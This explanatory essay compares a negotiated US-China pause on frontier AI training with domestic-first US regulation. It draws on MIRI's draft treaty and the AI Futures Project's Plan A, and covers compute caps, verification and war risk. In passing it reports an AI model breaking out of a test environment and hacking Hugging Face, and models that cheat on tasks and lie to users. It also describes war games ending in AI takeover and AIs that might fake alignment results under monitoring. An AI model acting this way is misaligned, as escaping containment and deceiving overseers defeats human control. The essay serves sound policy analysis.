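# A US-China treaty to pause frontier AI training or regulation at home first: how analysts compare the two and the war risk of each

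## The choice, and how scenarios are used to study it

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the world's most capable AI models, and the American companies are ahead. Several of them say they are trying to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Many people who work on AI, including some at those companies, want governments to slow this down. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

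Supporters of a slowdown disagree about what should come first. Some want Washington and Beijing to negotiate a verified pause, while others want the United States to regulate its own developers and then invite or press China to match. Opponents of both approaches think the United States should stay as far ahead of China as it can. Besides affecting the speed of AI development, each sequence creates its own occasions for conflict between two nuclear powers.

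### What each option would look like

A negotiated pause is an agreement between governments to stop or cap the training of the most capable models, with checks on both sides. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, described one in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group recommended a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario's chapter for 2029, in which the owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their big purchases and sales of chips. In the chapter, American and Chinese inspectors enter data centres in each other's countries, and companies in both countries halt all new training runs but keep serving customers with existing models.

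Under domestic-first regulation, one country imposes rules on its own developers before any agreement exists, then asks or presses the other to match them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes several versions. In one, Washington requires each leading company to spend at least 70 percent of its computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, most of which it must publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies, with about as much access as a trusted employee, check how the computing power is used. No Chinese official takes part. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, now thinks the United States should regulate at home and then invite China to match it, according to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

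### Why computing power is the handle

A company trains a model by feeding enormous amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing the numbers to improve the outputs. Running the finished model to answer a user's question is called inference. Frontier training means training the most capable general models of the day. It takes very large amounts of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. Analysts often count compute in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common reference point, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes roughly 8,000 chip-years, or 32,000 H100s working for three months.

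Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to the July scenario, set out the case for controlling compute in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies can design AI chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Most of the chips end up in data centres as large as small cities, which draw as much electricity as power plants produce. It is hard to hide 32,000 chips, so governments can find these data centres, count the chips going in and, if necessary, shut the centres down. Governments can't control algorithms in the same way, because anyone can copy one across a border in seconds.

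Control over compute may not last, because chips and algorithms improve every year. Alexander grants that a model that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only a university's hardware. If that happened, neither a treaty partner nor a domestic regulator could count on finding the people training it.

### Why fear of AI and fear of the rival go together

When Lawfare asked Kokotajlo what problems superintelligence would bring, he listed loss of control, concentration of power and a third world war, in that order. A government that feared losing control of such a system could still have reason to build it, because the ability to outthink people at everything, which makes the system hard to control, would also make it valuable in war, espionage and trade. Anthropic, a leading US developer, argues that the political systems in which the most capable AI appears will shape the rules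 for its use, and that democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes, should hold that responsibility.

If one country stops alone, the rival that keeps going gets the advantage if superintelligence turns out to be controllable, and loses control of a system that endangers both countries if it doesn't. Stopping alone therefore makes sense only if it also slows the rival, if the rival decides to stop too, or if the country can do something useful in the months before the rival catches up. Much of the argument for regulating at home first consists of claims that these conditions hold.

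According to Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful story, because a country that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Kokotajlo conceded that Ngo may be right, but said his own group talks about a race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms. The two men agree that AI differs from earlier arms races in the danger it poses to its owner. Nuclear weapons seldom threaten the state that owns them, whereas Kokotajlo thinks advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions. If he is right, each government has a selfish reason to hold back, whatever it thinks of the other.

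How long a country can safely hold back depends on its lead and on the follower's catch-up time. The lead is how many months ahead its best models are. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped. Part of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning the leader's advances that are published, copied or stolen. When the leader stops, the follower has less to copy, so catch-up time can be longer than the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months and China's catch-up time at about a year.

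A few months would matter more during takeoff, the period when AI does most AI research and capabilities rise very fast. In the no-slowdown timeline that Hamamoto reproduces from the July scenario, AI makes software research 25 times faster than today by the middle of 2030 and 250 times faster by the end of that year. A country half a year behind would then work at a tenth of the leader's pace.

### Three ideas from the study of war

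A security dilemma arises when the steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Suppose a country fears invasion and buys artillery. Its neighbour sees guns that can reach its towns, cannot tell what they are for, and buys guns too. Both end up spending a great deal and are in more danger than before. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. The second condition is acute for data centres, since the same building can train a model for drug discovery or one for cyberattack. Marsh worried in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that measures to help the United States race faster would worsen a security dilemma that the United States and China are already in.

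A commitment problem arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Suppose two states dispute a province that yields 100 a year. A war would settle ownership for good and cost each side the equivalent of 10 a year. Today the stronger state would have a 70 percent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 70 − 10 = 60 a year to it and 30 − 10 = 20 to its rival. A split of 65 to 35 leaves both better off than war. But the rival is growing, and in five years the odds will have reversed. Fighting will then be worth 60 a year to the rival, more than the 35 it gets from the split. It can sincerely promise today to keep to the split, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise. In 1995, James Fearon made this one of the standard explanations of war between rational states.

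Preventive war is an attack that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes is days or hours away. In the example of the province, the stronger state can expect at most 40 a year once the odds have reversed, against 60 a year from fighting today. Even if the rival handed over the entire 100 for the first five years, the stronger state would be 200 ahead of what war would have brought, then lose 20 of that lead every year. After fifteen years, war would have been the better choice. Israel followed similar reasoning when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, because Iraq had no bomb yet but might have one later. A government that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first could conclude that it will never again be as able to resist as it is now.

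In an AI agreement, the commitment problem takes the form of breakout, in which one side secretly or openly resumes banned development to gain a decisive advantage. Promises cannot rule this out, so negotiators turn to verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps to the rules. Verification helps only if it leaves enough time to act within the response window, the time a country has to detect the other's breakout and act before it succeeds. If a banned project needs twelve months and inspectors notice it after nine, three months remain for diplomacy, sabotage or force.

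Regulation at home does not remove the problem, because the United States would be restraining itself without a promise from China, and China would have no assurance that the restraint would last. The AI Futures Project sees it as an advantage of domestic rules that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

### What a scenario exercise does

No two governments have ever paused frontier training, so there is no record of how either path ends, and many analysts write scenarios instead. They start with assumptions, such as how fast AI improves, how large the lead is and who holds office. They then work forward by month or year, describing what each actor does and how the others respond.

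The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues for testing proposals with scenarios. At every step the writer should ask "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?" It is in equilibrium if every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. A step fails if the story needs someone to act against their own interest and gives no reason why they would. An agreement on AI safety, for instance, binds countries that would otherwise be racing, so the writer has to assume they are looking for ways out of it.

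The group found an error in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outdo the best human programmers. Working through the dates, the writers saw that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist yet. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story and changed their advice on what governments should do now. The same method shows that the slogan of beating China in an AI race leaves out what the winner would do next. The essayist Gwern, whom the group quotes, asks whether the winner would use a year of supremacy before China caught up to hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy the economic growth and wait.

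Passing the test proves little. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which helps the client reject bad bids but does not settle who should get the contract. Detail also misleads, because people rate an event as more likely when they can picture it easily, and a writer who has spent months on one path may forget how many others there are. A reader of the essay objected that asking whether the world is in equilibrium assumes that leaders follow their country's interests, and pointed to tariffs and incoherent chip export policy as signs that some leaders act on ego or whim.

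The July scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, assumes that America makes only good decisions. Other countries follow their incentives and try to thwart America when that benefits them, as Astral Codex Ten explains. The scenario therefore tests, to some extent, whether China would sign a treaty, but hardly tests whether Washington would propose one. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a stress test cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends. The objection is sound as far as American politics goes, but it does not undermine the scenario's account of how a deal could work once both governments wanted one.

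### Forecasts, recommendations, models and games

Four kinds of work appear in this debate, and they support different conclusions.

A forecast describes what its writers think is most likely to happen. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the AI Futures Project wrote its best guess at each point about what would come next. Such a forecast can be checked against events. Hamamoto reports that when the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace it had assumed. But a forecast of the default path gives little information about policies that nobody adopts on that path.

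The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation written as a scenario, though it looks like a forecast. It shows "what we think should happen, not what will happen", according to the post announcing it. Five of its authors put the chance of something like Plan A occurring at between 3 and 15 percent, so they would not consider the plan refuted if it didn't happen. A scenario like this can show whether the parts of a plan fit together, but the benefits its authors expect from the plan are still predictions, and readers have to judge them that way.

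In a formal model, the assumptions are equations. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast. If that ratio held throughout, research speed would grow roughly with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute would make research ten times as fast. The main advantage of a model is that anyone who doubts the guess can change the exponent and see how much the conclusion changes. But the model cannot show that the relation holds at scales nobody has tried. The dispute over the province is also a formal model, and it leaves out pride, error and misread intentions.

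In a tabletop exercise or war game, people play the governments and companies, each pursuing the goals of their role, so the author of a plan does not control how opponents respond to it. Kokotajlo's example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one of Japan's war games before the battle, the officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they won in much the same way. A game can reveal a countermove that no lone writer would have thought of, but this is useful only if the organisers don't ignore it. A game can't show how likely an outcome is, because a handful of sessions with stand-ins for the real leaders is a small, unrepresentative sample.

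Some groups write several scenarios to map what could happen rather than to test a particular plan. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has published five, ranging from a plateau in AI capabilities to a rapid takeoff. It wrote them to show how the problems policymakers face depend on assumptions about progress and power.

### Two sets of scenarios, and where the options fall

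As of July 2026, the AI Futures Project sorts the possible US responses into five plans. In Plan D the companies race at nearly full speed, in Plan C the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, and in Plan B the United States also sabotages China's AI programme to gain time. Plan A is a verified international slowdown followed by a controlled increase in capabilities, and Plan S is an indefinite halt. Marsh's earlier essay used "burn the lead" for Plan B, but the name now refers to Plan C, so it may mean a different plan in older discussions.

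The other set comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four futures: an internationally agreed halt, for which governments first build an "off switch"; a US national project that races for unilateral control; a light-touch policy much like today's; and a world in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another. They rate the risk of war as low under the halt, medium under light-touch policy, and high under the national project and the threat of sabotage. These ratings are their own judgements, and both favour the halt.

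| Position | AI Futures Project | Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated pause | Plan A; Plan S if the halt is indefinite | Off switch and halt |
| Domestic-first regulation | No exact slot; closest to Plan C+, and borders on Plan A if China matches | No exact slot; between light-touch policy and the halt |
| Stay ahead of China | Plan D; Plan C with a short slowdown; Plan B with sabotage | US national project |

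Plan C+ is a variant from a supplement to *AI 2040*. According to Hamamoto, it covers domestic regulation that slows development by at least two months, without sabotage and with measures such as export controls. It matches the first step of domestic-first regulation but omits the approach to China. The supplement also mentions a "domestic-first Plan A", but Hamamoto's table of the authors' estimates has no row for it. On MIRI's side, a requirement that companies devote 95 percent of their compute to customers and safety research goes well beyond a light touch but falls short of a halt. Barnett and Scher say research is still needed on how international a halt must be, and how soon.

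The gap in the AI Futures Project's set of scenarios comes from a plot decision. In *AI 2040*, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China is made. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he might regret this. He now thinks that serious regulation at home would probably come first, and that China would be more likely to agree if the United States were already living under a good version of the rules. *AI 2040* assumes its order of events from the outset, so it is not evidence that a deal has to come before domestic rules.

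## The case for a negotiated pause

The argument for a treaty assumes that neither country will stop alone for long and that both will lose if neither stops. If so, the two countries have to pause together. Since neither government trusts the other, each must be able to verify that the other is complying.

### Why restraint would have to be mutual

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year. Both groups think safety research needs much longer. If China paused too, the delay would be longer, but unless the pause was enforced elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues, who work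 at MIRI, therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that nearly every state eventually joins.

The second premise rests mainly on the state of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody can give a trained model a particular goal by adjusting its numbers by hand. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick today's models into ignoring their restrictions, and that the models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. They expect harder problems once AI is capable enough for a mistake to be permanent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions that can't be checked against past cases,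 because no such AI has existed.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives an imagined American national-security official two reasons to accept the premise even if the official thinks the danger of losing control is small. The first is that whoever commands the superintelligences might use them to end American democracy, and not even the president or an AI company's chief executive can be confident of winning the struggle to command them. The second is that countries that expect to be powerless within months might start a war while they still can.

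The more a government expects to gain from racing, the greater the danger must be before it prefers mutual restraint. In an example with invented numbers, a government scores 0 if both countries hold back, +20 if it gets a controllable superintelligence first, −20 if its rival does, and −100 if either country loses control. If the United States has an 80 percent chance of finishing first, and the winner has a probability p of losing control, the expected US score from racing is (1 − p)(0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20) − 100p = 12 − 112p, which is negative once p exceeds about 11 percent. China's expected score is −12 − 88p, which is negative even if p is zero. With p at 30 percent, the United States can expect about −22 from racing and −44 from stopping while China continues, so it would prefer that both stop but has no reason to stop first.

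With the same numbers, an agreement based on trust alone would not be enough. If the other side is holding back, the expected gain from cheating is 20(1 − p) − 100p = 20 − 120p, which is positive whenever p is below about 17 percent. A government that puts p at 30 percent has no reason to cheat, but it cannot see what its rival believes, and a rival that puts p at 5 percent has a good reason to cheat. People who would rather race can accept this arithmetic but put p lower or the value of finishing first higher.

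### MIRI's draft agreement

The idea of a treaty limiting training compute is older than MIRI's draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute, negotiations to set up an agency to enforce it, and tested emergency plans. MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, also limits compute, and adds limits on research and a council through which Washington and Beijing would run the agreement.

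MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes the draft treaty's fifteen articles. The draft's stated purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence in a stable and verifiable way. Article I bars signatories from developing or deploying superintelligence and from letting anyone in their territory work towards it. Signatories need not enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement, but they must not obstruct reasonable efforts to do so. The draft is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has restricted the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970.

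Articles II and IV turn that ban into numbers.

| Training compute | What the draft allows |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may train, without approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Training with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No new training |
| Further training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP | None |

These limits are low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. The draft would thus forbid training runs a tenth the size of GPT-4's, although people could keep using existing models. Without the separate limit on further training, companies could also keep improving the large models they already have.

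A developer who wanted to train in the middle band would report its code, data and expected FLOP to a new Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run, and the body could halt it partway through. The body could also authorise specialised runs, such as those for medicine or safety research.

Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to move them into monitored facilities. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban applies.

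Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting them too high could be disastrous. They also expect algorithms to improve, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a more capable model in a few years than it does now. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, for example, then in three and a half years 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP today.

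Article VIII restricts research for the same reason. The restrictions cover training methods that would greatly raise general capability or cut the compute required, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many sites, which would make the training harder to detect. The Coalition Technical Body would review some of this work, and signatories would prohibit the rest. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as one precedent. Under that act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The draft also authorises force against a superintelligence project as a last resort.

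Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think a race would be worse.

MIRI expects governments to agree to all this in stages. First, the two countries would jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking chips and research at home, and fund early work on verification. Next, their officials would set up secure channels, tell each other about their most capable systems, and give notice of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate verifiable limits and test inspection methods together. Finally, they would turn the limits into an agreement and recruit other countries. Much of the first stage is domestic policy, which either government could begin without the other.

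### AI 2040: Plan A

Plan A accepts both premises and proposes something much less like a halt. In its scenario, according to the AI Futures Project, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 without intervention. After the 2029 deal, frontier training stops for about six months while the two governments set up monitoring, then resumes under a cap on capability. According to Astral Codex Ten, both governments raise the cap at the same time and rate. Around 2035 the companies reach AI that matches top human experts in practically every profession, and they stop again. (Kokotajlo has dated this second pause to the mid-2030s in one place and the late 2030s in another.) They restart around 2040, after researchers have solved alignment. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue indefinitely.

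Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan has four principles: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible.

Buying time means barring companies from letting AI automate AI research as fast as it can. Progress would continue at roughly the pace of the last couple of decades. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

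The plan requires much more transparency than MIRI's draft. Data centres that train models would publish logs of their activity, so that anyone could see how a company built a model and what values it tried to instil. Data centres that serve customers would keep conversations private, and companies would not have to release the finished models for download. Kokotajlo had to argue for this level of transparency with his co-authors, some of whom thought ordinary audits would be enough. He thinks it is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. Publishing the training methods would give up America's lead over China in algorithms, which may help persuade Beijing to agree. In return, the deal in the scenario preserves America's lead in compute.

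AI would spread widely mostly as a result of slowing the leaders and publishing methods, which would let more companies and countries catch up. No single firm or government would then control the only large workforce of expert AIs. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator.

Countries would keep building data centres while the deal lasted, so if it collapsed, a new race would start with far more compute than the old one. To make the deal reversible, the plan would have the governments destroy whatever they had built since signing.

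The second pause comes at expert level because the plan's proponents think people can still control such systems and get an enormous amount of work out of them. Models from different companies would monitor one another, while teams of testers tried to defeat the monitoring. Researchers would retrain the models until they were honest in ordinary conditions, then use vast numbers of them to develop alignment methods that would hold for superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish this work in a decade. The plan therefore relies on AIs that nobody fully trusts yet, and it would lose its main source of progress if they learned to fake their results.

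People outside AI laboratories would still see rapid economic change during the pause. In the scenario, world output is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The scenario presents most of that growth as a benefit of the plan, because people would get much of what AI can offer before anyone built superintelligence.

### What stops, for how long, and what ends it

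| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | All frontier training for about six months, then anything above a rising cap |
| What continues | Use of existing models, small training runs, narrow AI | Frontier training under the cap, and rapid growth in data centres |
| How long | Potentially decades | About 11 years, with a full stop from around 2035 to 2040 |
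| What ends it | Broad agreement that alignment methods work | A solution to alignment that governments accept |

Both designs would end the pause for nearly the same reason, so most of the disagreement is about how long it should last. MIRI wants a halt that lasts as long as the problem does. *Plan A* argues that a treaty has a limited life and that its makers should use it while it lasts. Alexander's examples in the Astral Codex Ten post are the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. He also argues that each side might hide about 1.5 percent of its chips and that a secret project on that scale could become dangerous after a decade or more. *Additional research for Plan A*, however, reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and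 still have substantial uncertainty.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to supporting a full shutdown if he became convinced that stable deals can last for decades. His argument about short-lived treaties also counts against his own Plan A, which has to last from 2029 to 2040, through at least two American presidential elections, when the Iran nuclear deal did not last through one.

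His group has run about 100 war games, which offer a little evidence. In roughly 10, Washington and Beijing already wanted something like Plan A at the start, and those games went much better on average. About two of them still went badly. The players restricted compute without looking at how companies used it, and they cut it so far that few people could work with advanced models and alignment research made little progress. After a couple of years a new US administration lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and the AIs took over. A long halt under MIRI's draft could fail in the same way if its restrictions also held back safety research. But two games are very weak evidence, and the organisers also wrote the plan that came out better.

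### The authors' odds

Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours, a little higher than the range in Hamamoto's table. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 15 to 18 percent, according to the host of Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*. Apparently he expects alarming incidents to make governments more willing to agree to a pause.

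Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments carry out the plan. Combined with the estimated chance of adoption, this implies a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe. He still recommends it because he thinks a loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. If that risk is 50 percent and the race is the only alternative, raising the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points would cut the overall risk by about 3.5 points.

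Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. If extinction makes up most of Kokotajlo's 15 percent estimate, Plan A fails by their standard even when everyone follows it. Whether their own draft would do better depends on how likely a decades-long halt is to break down and what would happen if it did.

### Who decides when to raise the cap

Neither design has a settled test for when it is safe to go further. This gap is especially serious for Plan A, because Kokotajlo thinks the plan is most likely to fail by regulators approving a dangerous system they believe is safe, probably in the first years of the deal.

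He told 80,000 Hours that governments would work it out case by case. Everyone would see what everyone else was training, and a country that disliked what it saw could "bargain, threaten, plead". He hopes this would lead to a more formal process. Publishing the research helps, because thousands of outside scientists could spot a mistake that a captured or under-staffed regulator had missed. But it doesn't determine who prevails when Washington thinks a training run is safe and Beijing does not. Since each country regulates its own companies, the run would presumably go ahead unless the other side found a way to stop it.

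Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the cap stays where it is by default. The Executive Council acts by unanimous consent and at first includes only the United States and China, so either country can block a change. That makes a reckless increase unlikely, but it also makes it hard to lower the cap, which the council would have to do from time to time as algorithms improved. The head of the Coalition Technical Body can tighten the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. A government that wanted more capable AI could therefore get it slowly by blocking every reduction.

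### No agreed exit

A government may hesitate to sign a pause if it cannot tell how the pause ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a July 2026 workshop, examines this problem, assuming an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps training compute. It distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap, from a termination condition, which permanently ends the agreement.

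Past treaties are little help in deciding when a pause should end. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty lapses. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Supporters of a pause could reply that governments signed those treaties anyway, but the comparison is weak because the dangers of nuclear and biological weapons do not go away after a period of research, whereas both AI treaty designs treat the restrictions as temporary.

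Finke's most important requirement for a relaxation condition is that it be met only when the risk has fallen. Such a condition is hard to write because companies with money at stake will try to satisfy its wording whether or not the risk has fallen. If the cap rose whenever models passed an honesty test, developers would train their models to pass it. A council of experts could use its judgement instead, but then a government might be bound by people who were more cautious than it was or who cared less about unemployment. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race, and everyone who wanted it to lapse would know when to lobby.

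The paper recommends that governments agree to a cap for a fixed period and set up a new organisation at the start. At the end of the period, the organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. Members could withdraw early only in extraordinary circumstances. The proposal's main attraction, it seems to me, is that governments could sign before they agreed on what counts as safe. But this would also postpone the hardest argument until companies were expecting the cap to end.

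The two texts differ on how much notice a member should give before leaving. Finke suggests four months, because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. MIRI requires 12 months, during which the other signatories may make sure that the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence. No single notice period works well both for responding to outsiders and for preventing a member's breakout. Neither period constrains a government that secretly resumes training without giving notice.

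### Algorithms that improve outside the data centres

In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that controlling giant data centres might not avert extinction, because researchers who can publish freely might find a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI would run on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research, as the US government has restricted military radar research since the Second World War. Plan A would instead have companies publish their methods.

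Others replied that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute (one put the share at about 90 percent), and that Plan A includes substantial efforts to slow that progress. Restrictions on what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge whether a company's safety claims were true. One participant raised a more awkward problem with secrecy. If American and Chinese officials were posted in each other's laboratories and one of them found such an algorithm, both governments would know it and either could run it in secret. The deal would then survive only if both governments were too afraid of the technology to use it.

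MIRI's draft at least addresses the danger by prohibiting the research. The ban would be hard to enforce because an algorithm can start as an idea in someone's head. It might still work well enough if most important advances need big experiments, an assumption behind the replies to the objection. If they don't, neither design is safe for long, though MIRI's would probably delay the danger longer.

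Another variant would tightly restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. One supporter in the same discussion thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, criticises Plan A because the compute accumulated during the deal is "dry tinder" for a much faster race if the deal fails. Restricting chips would answer this criticism, because new chips take time to build and a race that began with fewer of them would start more slowly. Kokotajlo was sympathetic, but told 80,000 Hours that new kinds of algorithm are riskier than more compute, because they can break the methods that keep existing models under control. Spare compute could also make it possible to build models in the most trustworthy way, even if that needed ten times as much computation.

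### Too much surveillance

Both designs would give the US and Chinese governments new powers to watch people and companies, and officials in either country might abuse those powers. When 80,000 Hours suggested to Kokotajlo that a president who wanted to be a dictator could exploit Plan A, he called the idea "totally false". He argued that dictatorship is most likely when one group controls an AI far ahead of everyone else's, which the plan is meant to prevent. Published training records would also make it harder to build a chatbot that secretly promotes its owner or the government.

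This argument is persuasive about a secret lead in AI but less so about other ways to seize power. Kokotajlo recalled one of his group's exercises in which researchers had solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator anyway and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Europe and many Americans tried and failed to stop them.

Plan A would mainly monitor companies that train frontier models, and their customers would keep about as much privacy as they have now. MIRI's draft would also affect academic researchers. Its limit of 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, and governments would check compliance with its research ban through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. MIRI replies that most households would never own enough hardware to notice the limit, and that scientists could continue nearly all work except research that leads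 towards superintelligence or undermines verification.

The reply may weaken with time. If dangerous training comes to need less hardware, as Alexander expects, governments that want to keep preventing it will have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. He thinks stopping this trend entirely could require measures that look authoritarian, which is one of his reasons for wanting to finish within a couple of decades.

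## The case for regulating at home first, then asking or pressing China to match

A domestic law needs only Congress and the president, while neither treaty design stops anything until Beijing agrees. *AI 2040* puts that agreement in 2029. But according to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's median date for AI fully automating AI research is the end of 2028, so by his forecast the treaty has at best an even chance of arriving before that happens.

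### Why start at home

In late July 2026, the month his group published Plan A, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the scenario was too "DC-brained" because it assumed the United States couldn't regulate until China did the same. He agreed with Ngo that this conceded too much, since a large part of the American public already wants heavy regulation whatever other countries do. He had changed his mind and now leaned towards the United States regulating first, then watching China and proposing a deal if it raced ahead recklessly. His ideas for the rules were tentative because his team hadn't yet done the work.

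Early rules would also create the agencies and equipment that a treaty needs. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should start building this capacity while the danger is still uncertain, because it takes so long. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. It also wants the centre to work with industry to develop verification technology and build one data centre whose activity outsiders can fully check.

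Counting chips is one task that each country can do alone. Kokotajlo points out that for a deal to work, it matters more that Beijing knows where China's chips are than that Washington does. If smuggling has left Beijing unable to account for its own chips, it can't prove that it is complying, even if it is sincere. Washington has the same problem with American chips and can solve it without anyone's permission.

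Supporters also expect American rules to show good faith. Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. China has its own debate about whether it can risk being cautious, and he thinks a serious American effort might give the people there who favour safety more room to act. Rules are better evidence of good faith than speeches because American companies have to pay for them. By the same logic, a law that adds 1 percent to the cost of training is weak evidence that the United States would give up a decisive advantage.

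Kokotajlo thinks that slowing American companies may be the most effective way to slow Chinese ones, because he sees much of Chinese progress as "parasitic" on American progress. For instance, once Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents began to work, companies elsewhere invested in them too. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence has penetrated the American companies. Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation.

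*America First*, a 2026 newsletter post, reaches a similar conclusion from what American companies say about Chinese copying. The post admits that this is speculation. It relies mostly on social media posts, and it notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. That would be worth doing, but even a high share would not show how fast Chinese researchers could progress once they had nothing left to copy.

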